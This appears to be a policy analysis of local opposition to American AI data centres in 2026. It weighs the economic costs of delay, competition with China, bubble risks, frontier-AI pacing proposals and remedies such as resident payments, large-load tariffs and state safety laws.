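The companies' commitments are some of the best evidence of what they expect. At the end of September Google had agreed to future purchases worth $924bn, and to leases and other obligations worth $152bn that had not yet begun. The six companies that Moody's follows have lease commitments totalling more than $1.2tn. Managers would be reluctant to commit that much if they expected local opposition to leave them without buildings.

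SpaceX, which now owns large AI data centres, raised its plan for 2027 from 10 GW to about 13 GW in the autumn. SemiAnalysis found 3.6 GW under construction in early November and could identify a little over 9 GW in total. The remaining 4 GW or so would have to come from sites that outsiders haven't yet found or that SpaceX hasn't yet secured. A company that still has to secure sites is more exposed to a hostile council than one that owns its land and has its permits.

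Investors in electricity companies worry that planned data centres won't come, because a utility's shareholders may then have to bear part of the cost of the plants and lines it built for them. After the midterms, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data-centre capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

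Orennia's 191 GW is three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028. It counts plans regardless of how likely they are to be built, and developers in Texas alone had asked for several times the grid's record demand. The figure measures how much planned capacity a policy change could affect and is not a forecast of cancellations.

The stock market reacted more sharply, if Newsweek was right to link the $3tn fall in share prices after the election to fears of restrictions. The 2.3 GW of delays from local moratoria seem too small to explain a loss of that size. Investors may have been pricing in a national policy that doesn't exist yet, or they may have sold for other reasons, such as the companies' shrinking free cash flow.

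### The comparison with fracking

Opponents of data centres sound much like earlier opponents of fracking, the technique of pumping fluid into rock to release oil and gas. Egan compares the two groups and thinks both were protecting their land, water, quiet and electricity bills more than they were attacking a technology.

The history of fracking is encouraging for anyone who wants the AI buildout to continue. New York announced a ban in 2014, but Pennsylvania, which shares the same shale, kept drilling, and American natural gas production rose by more than 40% over the next ten years. The ban affected New York and companies with leases there, but hardly changed the national total.

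In one respect, companies building data centres should find it even easier than gas companies to escape a ban. They can build anywhere with enough power and a fibre-optic cable, while gas companies can drill only where there is gas.

The comparison with fracking is weaker when it comes to which states refuse. New York produced little gas, so the country lost little when the state banned fracking. Texas is the largest market for new data centres, and it has already stopped issuing permits once. The equivalent would have been Texas banning fracking. When voters in the Texas city of Denton did ban it in 2014, the state legislature overruled them within months. In 2026 the state's Republican governor ordered the pause on data centres himself, and his Democratic opponent wanted a longer one.

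Fracking also had more local support. Landowners who leased their mineral rights received a share of the income for as long as the well produced, so in many rural counties thousands of families wanted drilling to continue. A data centre's developer pays for the land once, and usually buys it from a few sellers. Neighbours may benefit from lower property taxes, but they don't receive monthly payments.

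Timing is another difference. A company can drill a shale well and sell the gas within months, so if state bans had reduced national production, the drop would have appeared quickly in the figures. Data-centre construction in 2026 mostly reflects decisions that councils and companies made in 2024 and 2025.

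## What would be lost if the buildout slowed?

If all of AI's economic gains arrived a year late, the United States would lose between $0.2tn and $6tn of output in total, depending on which forecast is right. Local opposition has delayed only a small part of the buildout, so it has probably cost far less so far. Whether China would overtake the West depends more on chips than on local planning decisions.

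The Economist's list of possible losses included productivity, new medicines, better education and public services, and the West's lead over China. Stenlund's summary gives no figures for any of them.

### What AI investment adds to growth now

Building data centres adds to gross domestic product (GDP) before anyone uses them, but by less than the total spent, because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $1m server assembled in Taiwan, investment rises by $1m, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract. The purchase therefore adds nothing to American GDP. The electricians' wages and any software written in America do count.

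In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen estimated the buildout's contribution to growth by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results. In the last quarter of 2025, the spending added 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth, but imports offset 0.61 points, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth. Both figures include ordinary office computers and software, so AI's own share was smaller.

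The economy then sped up, growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, credits the AI buildout with part of an upward revision from 3.4%. But *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), an Econbrowser post by the economist Menzie Chinn, finds that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and chips, so the two roughly cancelled out. Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, the part of the buildout that employs the most Americans.

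Some estimates are higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Slok may not have subtracted imports, since the Fed economists' first-quarter figure would be similar, about 1.2 points, without that subtraction. The consultancy Capital Economics attributes about a third of American growth over the past year to AI.

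These contributions come from increases in spending, so they would vanish if spending stopped rising. In a $30tn economy, raising AI investment from $600bn to $750bn adds 0.5 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. Holding it at $750bn the next year adds nothing, although companies are still building at a record rate. A slowdown could therefore reduce growth even if companies cancelled none of the data centres under construction.

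Part of the loss would be temporary, because the buildout uses workers and materials that other industries want. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025, and that businesses in several regions can't find construction workers. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. If fewer data centres were built, some construction workers would move to other projects, though high interest rates are also holding back housing and might continue to.

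### How much AI could raise productivity

Spending on a data centre counts towards GDP whether or not the data centre proves useful. The lasting gain would be higher productivity, but economists disagree about its size. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found forecasts that AI would add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

The forecasts also measure different things. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. RAND, an American research organisation, divides growth in labour productivity into better-skilled workers, more equipment per worker, and a remainder, growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which comes from getting more out of the same workers and equipment. A company can raise its labour productivity by buying more computers without any gain in TFP.

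MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two of the best-known forecasts of total factor productivity (TFP), which use the same formula but reach very different answers. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy and that using it would be profitable for about 23% of that work within ten years. Companies that used it would save about 27% of labour costs, and labour was about 57% of the cost of the work. Multiplying the four numbers gives a TFP gain of 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

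The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used more optimistic assumptions and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. Doubling the first three of Acemoglu's numbers is enough to reach that range, because it multiplies his result by eight, to nearly 0.6 points a year.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a version of the same method but takes the savings from experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI models of different sizes. The savings were about three times earlier estimates, which alone would raise Acemoglu's 0.7% to only about 2%. The paper's estimate is 20% over ten years, mainly because it assumes that each new generation of models will cut task times further. The estimate therefore depends on continued scaling as much as on current models.

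Most institutions are closer to Acemoglu. Fortune (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to raise output by 1% by 2036, and that the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Oxford Economics expects generative AI to make the American economy about 3.5% more productive over a decade. According to the Canadian bank BMO, Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in a high number, though its revised figure is close to that of Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser. Furman expects annual labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, 冯 (2026) reports for the Chinese business news site Yicai in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?").

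So far, national figures show little effect of AI on productivity. Soto and colleagues compared industries by their exposure to AI and found that productivity had kept growing at roughly its old pace in all of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another Federal Reserve paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent improvement in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June, and AI has improved a great deal since, so this is weak evidence about the next ten years.

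Better models wouldn't settle the argument either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median forecast in each group was annual GDP growth of 2.5%. The experts expected growth of around 4% if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

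The economists gave that rapid scenario a 14% chance in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey closed in February 2026, and they might well give a higher number now. In September, Moll and Imas (2026) wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI's abilities was already happening. Even so, they thought growth of 4% to 5% was a more reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years than the 10% to 15% that Dario Amodei of Anthropic considers possible.

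### Wider use or more data centres

A large part of the potential gain from AI doesn't depend on better models. Furman argues that businesses use only a small part of what current models can do. Furman estimates that perhaps 10% of companies have learned to use AI and become much more productive. Most of the others have barely started, and some are less productive for now because they employ people to experiment with it. Carollo and colleagues likewise found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

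The obstacles holding these companies back are mostly internal. A hospital that wants AI to handle referrals has to connect it to patient records, decide who checks its work and retrain the staff. A new data centre in Indiana doesn't speed that up. Education and public services, two of the benefits on The Economist's list, probably face mostly internal obstacles too, since schools and government offices are slow to change how they work.

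A slower buildout could delay new drugs, but only those whose discovery is limited by computing power. More computing could help researchers find promising molecules sooner. A new drug would still usually spend years in clinical trials, and patients don't respond any faster to a treatment designed by a computer.

Wider use of even today's models would need some new capacity, because every answer takes computing time. Scarce capacity also keeps prices up. Slok has warned that the cost of using AI is squeezing some companies' profit margins, and Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*. A slower buildout would make AI more expensive for companies that are still deciding whether it is worth using.

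New models need new data centres most, because developers train them on very large numbers of chips. The highest forecasts depend on such models. The loss from a slower buildout would therefore be small if Acemoglu's numbers are right and large if the 20% estimate is.

### A year late or never built

Suppose AI raises output by an extra 0.5% each year until, after ten years, the economy is 5% larger than it would have been. For simplicity, this example keeps the economy without AI at $30tn and leaves out interest.

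If everything happens one year late, output in each of the ten years is 0.5%, or $150bn, lower than it would have been. In the eleventh year the delayed economy catches up. The total loss is $1.5tn, equal to one year of the full gain.

Now suppose the gain arrives on time but is a tenth smaller, so output ends up 4.5% higher instead of 5%. The loss totals about $0.8tn over the first ten years, which is less than the cost of the delay. But it then grows by $150bn a year, overtaking the cost of the delay in the fifteenth year and reaching $3.8tn after thirty. A small permanent loss can therefore cost more than a complete halt that ends after a year.

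The same rule gives a rough cost for a one-year delay under each forecast:

| Forecast | Gain after about ten years | Cost of a one-year delay to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% | $0.2tn |
| Congressional Budget Office | 1% | $0.3tn |
| Oxford Economics | 3.5% | $1.1tn |
| Aghion and Bunel | 5% to 13% | $1.5tn to $3.9tn |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% | $6tn |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some forecasts are for output and others for productivity. They are also based on gains arriving evenly. If most gains come near the end of the decade, a delay would cause smaller losses in the first years but the same total loss.

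Opponents have not come close to delaying all of AI by a year. If the gains rise in proportion to capacity, delaying a tenth of that capacity by six months would cost a twentieth of the amounts in the table, or about $50bn on the Oxford Economics forecast. That is probably too high, because a company short of computing power would give up its least valuable uses first.

Some losses might be permanent. A town that bans data centres may never get another offer, but the country loses the capacity only if nobody builds it elsewhere. A research project that loses its funding during a shortage might never restart. The most important possibility is one The Economist itself raised, that the West could lose its lead over China and be unable to win it back.

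### Competition with China

Measured by spending, the American lead is very large. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expects the United States to account for more than 80% of about $800bn of worldwide spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. That would leave at most $160bn for all other countries combined, so the United States would outspend China by at least four to one.

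Opposition would have to grow a great deal to change this. On a generous count, the cancellations of 2026 are worth about 7% of the largest companies' annual capital expenditure. If American spending fell by 7% and none of the lost spending moved elsewhere, the ratio would still be about 3.7 to one.

Comparing spending in dollars exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a building or a power line generally costs less in China. China is also better placed to build quickly. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding power stations much faster, while American developers wait years for a grid connection. Chinese residents are also far less able than Americans to stop a project the government wants.

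Chips are China's main weakness. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Export rules also stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chip-printing machines, which no other company makes. Without them, Chinese manufacturers struggle to produce equally good chips in large numbers. China has plenty of power but too few chips, so it gains nothing immediately when a council in Indiana turns down a data centre.

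If Chinese manufacturers solve their chip problem around the end of the decade, which country has more computing power would depend on electricity and construction speed. Most of the American sites refused in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later. AI is already important to China's economy as a whole. Capital Economics attributes more than half of Chinese growth in the second quarter of 2026, directly or indirectly, to AI-related activity.

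Computing capacity is also only part of a technological lead. If Chinese companies are a few months behind, an American delay of a year could in principle let them catch up, but only if it slowed the best American models and not the Chinese ones. A shortage of data-centre sites would probably affect ordinary customers before it affected the best models. It would affect the military lead even less directly, because armed forces need only a small share of a country's computing power and their advantage depends heavily on how well they use it.

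The refused projects whose outcomes are known did not move to China, which weakens the argument about China. Tract's replacement campus near Buckeye and Project Blue in Tucson both stayed in Arizona. The published totals of cancelled projects don't show how many customers found another site, so nobody can calculate the percentage. Moving to another American state is still the easiest choice for developers, because they can keep the same suppliers, lenders and customers.

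If several large states blocked new data centres, some projects would go abroad, most likely to allied countries, since American companies already run data centres in many of them. America would lose construction work, tax revenue and some control over the equipment, but its companies would keep the computing power. Moving to China makes little sense for an American company, which would need the US government's permission to take its best chips there.

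Europe has much less data-centre capacity, so restrictions there could leave European companies dependent on foreign facilities even if the West as a whole stayed ahead.

### A slower buildout and the risk of a bust

Some critics think the greater danger is building too much. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued this before the Senate banking committee in June 2026. She pointed to the industry's growing debts. Morgan Stanley expects more than $500bn of new AI-related borrowing worldwide in 2026. Many of the deals also depend on each other. OpenAI has promised over $1tn to chipmakers and cloud companies, some of which have invested in OpenAI. If its revenue disappoints, the losses would spread.

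Myers West cites an estimate that a crash could wipe out more than $20tn of household wealth, $3tn more than the 2008 financial crisis did. She also cites research suggesting that people spend about $35bn less for every $1tn lost in share value. On those figures, a $20tn loss would cut spending by about $700bn, or a little over 2% of GDP.

Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, is less worried. He uses the more common estimate that people cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar of lost share value. A fall of $10tn would then reduce spending by $200bn, or 0.65% of GDP, which he thinks an otherwise healthy economy could survive without a recession. Even a fall of $20tn would reduce spending by about 1.3% of GDP. Bivens also sees less fragile borrowing than before the 2008 crisis. Half of the wealth lost in that crisis was in housing, which affects spending much more than shares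 do.

Storm (2025), in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, predicted that the AI bubble would burst because larger models had stopped getting better, but they kept improving. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that AI has already raised productivity in controlled studies, which makes it hard to describe the whole boom as a bubble. It also cautions that shareholders don't necessarily receive the gains. Many of the companies that paid for AI could therefore lose money even if it becomes as useful as its makers hope.

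A slower buildout would leave less debt that might not be repaid. It could also waste less equipment, because AI chips lose most of their value within several years. By contrast, much of the excess fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s was still usable years later.

Local refusals are a clumsy way to get this benefit. A council judges noise, water and land, so it may reject a site that Google would have paid for in cash and approve one that depends on borrowed money and a single financially weak customer. Refusals could even cause the crash that critics want to avoid, if investors who had paid for rapid growth suddenly stopped expecting it. Myers West herself asked Congress for closer oversight of AI finance and an end to public support for the industry, which would both address the debt directly.

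Slower construction would also spare some residents higher bills and noise. They would benefit even if the data centre were built in the next county instead, where other people would then have the same complaints.

### Pacing frontier AI

Another group wants to slow the most advanced AI, usually called frontier AI, because it could be dangerous. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They worry that AI systems that do AI research could improve faster than people can check them.

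Amodei made a more detailed proposal in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Since he thinks AI could bring double-digit growth, he evidently considers the safety worth some delay. If a 90-day wait held up all of AI's gains, we would lose about a quarter of the amounts in the table above. The actual loss from one wait would be smaller, because people could keep using the existing models.

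Even someone who agrees with Amodei has reason not to welcome every blocked data centre, because a refusal changes where companies build capacity but doesn't limit what they do with it. Suppose a company expects to have 10 GW next year and plans to use 3 GW to develop new models and 7 GW to serve customers. If councils block 1 GW, the company can still use 3 GW for new models and cut the capacity for customers to 6 GW. Frontier development would then continue at the same speed, while hospitals and small businesses would pay more for the models that already exist. A company that feared falling behind its rivals would have good reason to make that choice.

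A council also can't tell which data centers matter for safety. The one it refuses might have run video streaming or an ordinary chatbot, while a laboratory trains its most powerful model at a site in another state that got its permits two years ago. A refusal also doesn't require anyone to test a model, so if a zoning dispute delays a dangerous one by six months, that time may pass without anyone examining it.

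If enough projects were refused, a shortage of computing power would eventually slow frontier research too, since companies can't train ever larger models without more chips and electricity. The national halt that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would come closer to causing such a shortage than any number of local votes, because developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. But it would stop only new construction, and companies could still train whatever they liked in data centres already running.

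## Would The Economist's remedies reduce opposition?

Some of the remedies probably would, mainly those that reduce the burden a data centre places on its neighbours. In surveys, opposition falls when a company has to cover its own power costs or accept binding rules. Cash offers have had mixed results, and there is little evidence that better statistics or more efficient public services would change anyone's mind about a data centre.

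In Stenlund's summary, The Economist proposes four priorities instead of sweeping regulation: share AI's gains, regulate concrete dangers, improve statistics and use AI in public services. The summary doesn't explain how governments would do any of this. Most of the practical tests so far come from American companies and states.

### Paying local people

Sharing the gains addresses the complaint that a town bears the burdens of a data centre while the benefits go elsewhere. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia experiment that supports this explanation for the opposition. Researchers randomly assigned 809 American adults to judge a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home. People's willingness to accept the facility depended largely on whether they expected it to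 benefit their town. They expected the least local benefit from data centres, though they thought the country would gain almost as much from them as from nuclear plants. A third of those who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favourably. Only 15% of those who judged a data centre mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those comments were sceptical.

The researchers varied the type of building but not the benefits, so the experiment can't show that a data centre offering more benefits would be as welcome as a warehouse. Respondents also rated data-centre developers the most likely of the four kinds of builder to break promises, which makes any promise of future benefits less persuasive.

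The simplest way to share the gains is to pay people. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, promoted a "data center dividend" modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents from the state's oil, gas and mineral royalties. President Trump took up the idea in a post on 21 October 2026. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) treats the Republicans' defeat two weeks later as evidence that the idea failed. But the election was a poor test, because no developer could have paid a dividend in two weeks.

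Surveys are more informative, though two of them give very different results:

| | University of Virginia, June | Heatmap Pro, October |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 2,642 adults who did not support a local data centre | 2,500 registered voters |
| Offer | One-time tax rebate for all residents, agreed with the local government | One-time cash payment |
| Hardest to persuade | 22% wanted more than $1m | A majority refused any amount |
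| Median price | $10,000 | About $10,000, among those who would take money |
| Implied support at $10,000 | Nearly 60% | Less than 25% |

The last row is a rough calculation. In the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), just under a fifth of all respondents already supported a local data centre, and half of the rest would support one for $10,000 or less. In Heatmap Pro's poll, fewer than half of voters would take any money, and only half of those would accept $10,000.

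The wording may explain some of the gap, because a tax rebate that a council negotiates for everyone sounds less like a bribe than cash does. Opposition also hardened between June and October. And if the Virginia researchers calculated their median without the people who refused any payment, real support at $10,000 would be well below 60%. Heatmap Pro's result is probably the safer guide to the response a developer would get at the end of 2026.

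NorthPoint, the developer behind a project linked to Amazon, made a real offer of this kind in June, when it wrote to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, promising a $10,000 "grant". The grant was conditional, and many households refused it, according to TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). Heatmap reports that residents compared the offer to a bribe. One township can't show what would happen elsewhere, but this offer matched the median price in both surveys and still caused an argument.

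Cost isn't the main obstacle to paying residents in rural areas. The UVA National Security Institute calculates that paying every resident of a median-sized county $10,000 would cost $240m. That is less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates the one-gigawatt Abilene campus cost to build and equip. The same offer would cost $10bn in a county of a million people, so direct payments suit thinly populated places, where most of the largest campuses go anyway. Richer residents also want more, with a median price of $50,000 in households earning over $150,000 a year.

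### Tax revenue

Property tax already spreads some of the gains. A Compass data centre in Topeka, Kansas, would pay an estimated $122m a year in property tax if assessors value the finished site at $3bn, News From The States reports. About $43m of that would go to the local school district, $37m to the county and $28m to the city. By comparison, a Mars factory in Topeka, which received tax relief, paid $2.8m in 2025.

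Most people don't think of this money when they picture a data centre. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 59% of 1,000 respondents said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind and 50% said environmental damage, while 27% said jobs and 27% said tax revenue.

Virginia's experience suggests that publicity would not be enough. The state has more data centres than any other, so its residents have had years to notice the tax revenue. Yet the share of voters comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to Development Docket's *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post-Schar School poll. Two-thirds wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption for large data centres. Many Virginians apparently see the state as giving money to the industry,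 and the exemption makes it harder to argue that the public is getting its share.

### Who pays for the power

A company can respond to fears about electricity bills by paying for the power plants and lines it needs. In March 2026 Trump announced a voluntary pledge by large AI and technology companies to protect other customers from higher bills. Boak and Daly (2026) report in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data-centre developers, had signed by late July. Trump promised that bills would fall because data centres would have electricity left over to put into the grid. Boak and Daly write that it is unclear whether customers would save anything.

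The pledge isn't binding, and even a company that keeps it can still push up wholesale prices.

A growing number of states have adopted binding versions, called large-load tariffs, which set separate terms for very large electricity customers. A tariff might require a data centre to sign a long contract and pay for the capacity it reserved even if it uses less, so that other customers don't bear the cost. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill with a similar purpose. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing and that the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the midterms (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

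Protecting households from higher energy bills should prevent some opposition. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* reports a POLITICO poll in which an extra $10 a month on energy bills halved support for a local data centre. At $25, 48% of those originally open to the project would oppose it, and at $50 almost 60% would. Most estimates of what data centres have added to household bills so far are below $10 a month, but forecasts for some regions are $10 or more. The poll measures how many supporters a developer would lose if bills rose, so it doesn't show that keeping bills flat would win over people who object to the noise.

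Some evidence suggests that company commitments can also weaken existing opposition. In October, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that support for statewide moratoria softened when AI companies committed to paying the electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. The Rainey Center, an American policy group, found that a message about the ratepayer pledge made respondents more supportive of data centres by a net 22 points, and a message about community benefits did so by 28.

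The Rainey Center's numbers probably overstate the effect, because it asked people how a favourable statement had just affected them. In Echelon Insights' before-and-after test, support rose by only four points.

### Local benefit agreements

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer makes specific promises to a local government or community, such as funding a fire station or staying below a noise limit. *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean* (Howell, 2026) reports that in McLean County, Illinois, where one such agreement was under discussion in October, some people called these contracts a tool of trust and others called them empty promises.

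Whether a promise is empty depends mostly on enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) examines ten signed agreements, some of which were so hard to find that the researchers had to file public records requests. Local officials told them that an agreement can't fix a gap in the zoning rules, and that an ordinance can't include what one developer has promised for one site. A town therefore needs both. Several interviewees didn't know of any data centre that had closed, so nobody has tested the clauses about who clears the site afterwards.

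All ten agreements were signed, so they can't show whether offering one makes approval more likely. The disputes described earlier provide mixed evidence. San Marcos turned down the Mayberry project despite stricter promises. Saline Township got payments worth about $6,100 per resident, but only by settling a lawsuit.

The terms of an agreement may matter as much as its value. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* reports on a YouGov survey that Stephen Ansolabehere designed for Harvard. He found that support for a data centre depended more on whether people thought it would make their community a better or worse place to live than on any other single factor. A limit on noise directly improves daily life for the nearest households, whereas a grant to the police department does not reduce the noise they hear.

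Meta is trying the grants through its Future Is for Everyone Fund, which will spend $1bn on teachers, police and fire departments in places where the company owns or plans data centres, according to Axios' *The new existential threat to AI*. That is less than 1% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026, and the fund is too new to show any effect on planning votes.

These agreements also don't reach most opponents. In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8% of those who opposed data centres knew of one near their home. A developer has nothing to offer the other 92%, but they can vote for governors, who can halt approvals across a state. An agreement might therefore win over a county board without making a statewide halt any less likely.

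Workers are the other large group that wants a share of the gains. A pay deal can settle a dispute like Samsung's, but local payments don't help a graduate who can't find a first job.

### Rules against cyberattacks and biological threats

Clear safety rules address the fear that AI itself is dangerous. If a government controls the worst risks, people have less reason to oppose the whole technology. Congress has passed no such law, so states have acted first.

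California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

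Both of The Economist's examples fall within this kind of law. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making biological weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. SB 53 requires the developer to explain how it assesses and limits these dangers and to follow its own plan, but it doesn't prohibit selling a model with these capabilities. Illinois goes further and will require an outside check. Smaller companies fall below the revenue threshold, and an American state would struggle to enforce its rules on a foreign company that lets anyone download its model.

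The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that such rules would make a data centre more acceptable. When the institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a data centre in their community with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, 38% wanted to keep it out and 47% would allow it.

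A 19-point fall is large, but the institute campaigns for such rules, and voters answering a survey can assume that guardrails work. The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data centre with guardrails. Those figures are less useful than the 38%, because they appear to come from a question whose alternative was a data centre without rules, and so reveal little about people who want no data centre at all.

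There is also disagreement about how much of the opposition concerns AI. Commenting on a survey of 2,007 adults in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*, Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First argues that the opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general. He says developers are directly exposed to an argument about how fast AI should move. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* fits this explanation poorly, because it reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points within a few months, to 61%, while their broader views of AI stayed stable.

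Most of that rise must have been caused by something other than changing views of AI, perhaps higher bills or news of other towns' disputes. Existing mistrust of AI may still have made people quicker to join the opposition. If this is right, safety rules could reduce opposition that comes from fear of AI but would not stop the recent growth. California's law was already in force while opposition was rising, though few of the people surveyed had probably heard of it.

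### Better statistics

Publishing reliable figures would address the complaint about secrecy and help governments see which of the other fears are justified. The largest gap in the electricity data is each data centre's hourly power use. Companies don't publish it, and local officials often can't. In Virginia, 25 of 31 localities had signed non-disclosure agreements with data-centre companies, according to UCLA's *Introducing POWERLESS*. The prices data centres pay for electricity are often confidential too.

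The Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, could collect hourly energy use from every large site, and state regulators could publish the contracts they approve. Texas has shown another way to get information, by making a site's place in the queue for power depend on providing it. Universities can only combine data that are already available. *New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View* (Cole, 2026) describes a public tracker that the University of Virginia launched in October, which maps data centres alongside energy, water, land use and policy.

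To study AI's effect on jobs, economists mostly compare occupations AI could affect with those it could not. They rarely know which employers introduced AI, how those employers used it, or whether they then hired fewer beginners. The Census Bureau already asks businesses about their use of AI, and state unemployment insurance records show whom each business employs. Linking the two would provide much of the missing information. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Those reports would not cover the people a company never hires, who seem to have been hurt most so far.

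Nobody has tested whether official statistics reduce opposition, and facts may have limited effect on a dispute that has already started. One local official told the Federation of American Scientists that most of the job was now "trying to establish a common understanding of facts". Interviewees in several states said that specific complaints about noise or pollution had turned into blanket opposition within a year.

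Even so, technical information can affect support. The Rainey Center told voters that many data centres reuse the water in their cooling systems for up to ten years. Afterwards, 37% said they were more supportive and 6% said they were less supportive. The statement is accurate for some designs but misleading for sites with cooling towers, so a town would need figures for its own project. Those figures could equally confirm residents' fears, but they would still help the council decide.

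### AI in public services

Using AI in hospitals, schools and government offices could give people a benefit they notice themselves. This addresses the general complaint that AI mainly enriches technology companies.

AI has already produced benefits that can be shown. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in a breast screening programme to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI deciding which scans needed a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

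No survey or project record shows that results like this make people more willing to live near a data centre. There is reason to doubt it, because respondents in the Virginia experiment already believed that data centres benefit the country and still didn't want one within 10 miles. A better screening programme would add to the national benefit without changing the benefits and drawbacks for people living nearby. It might have more effect on whether voters want to restrict AI generally.

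### Overriding, tightening or halting

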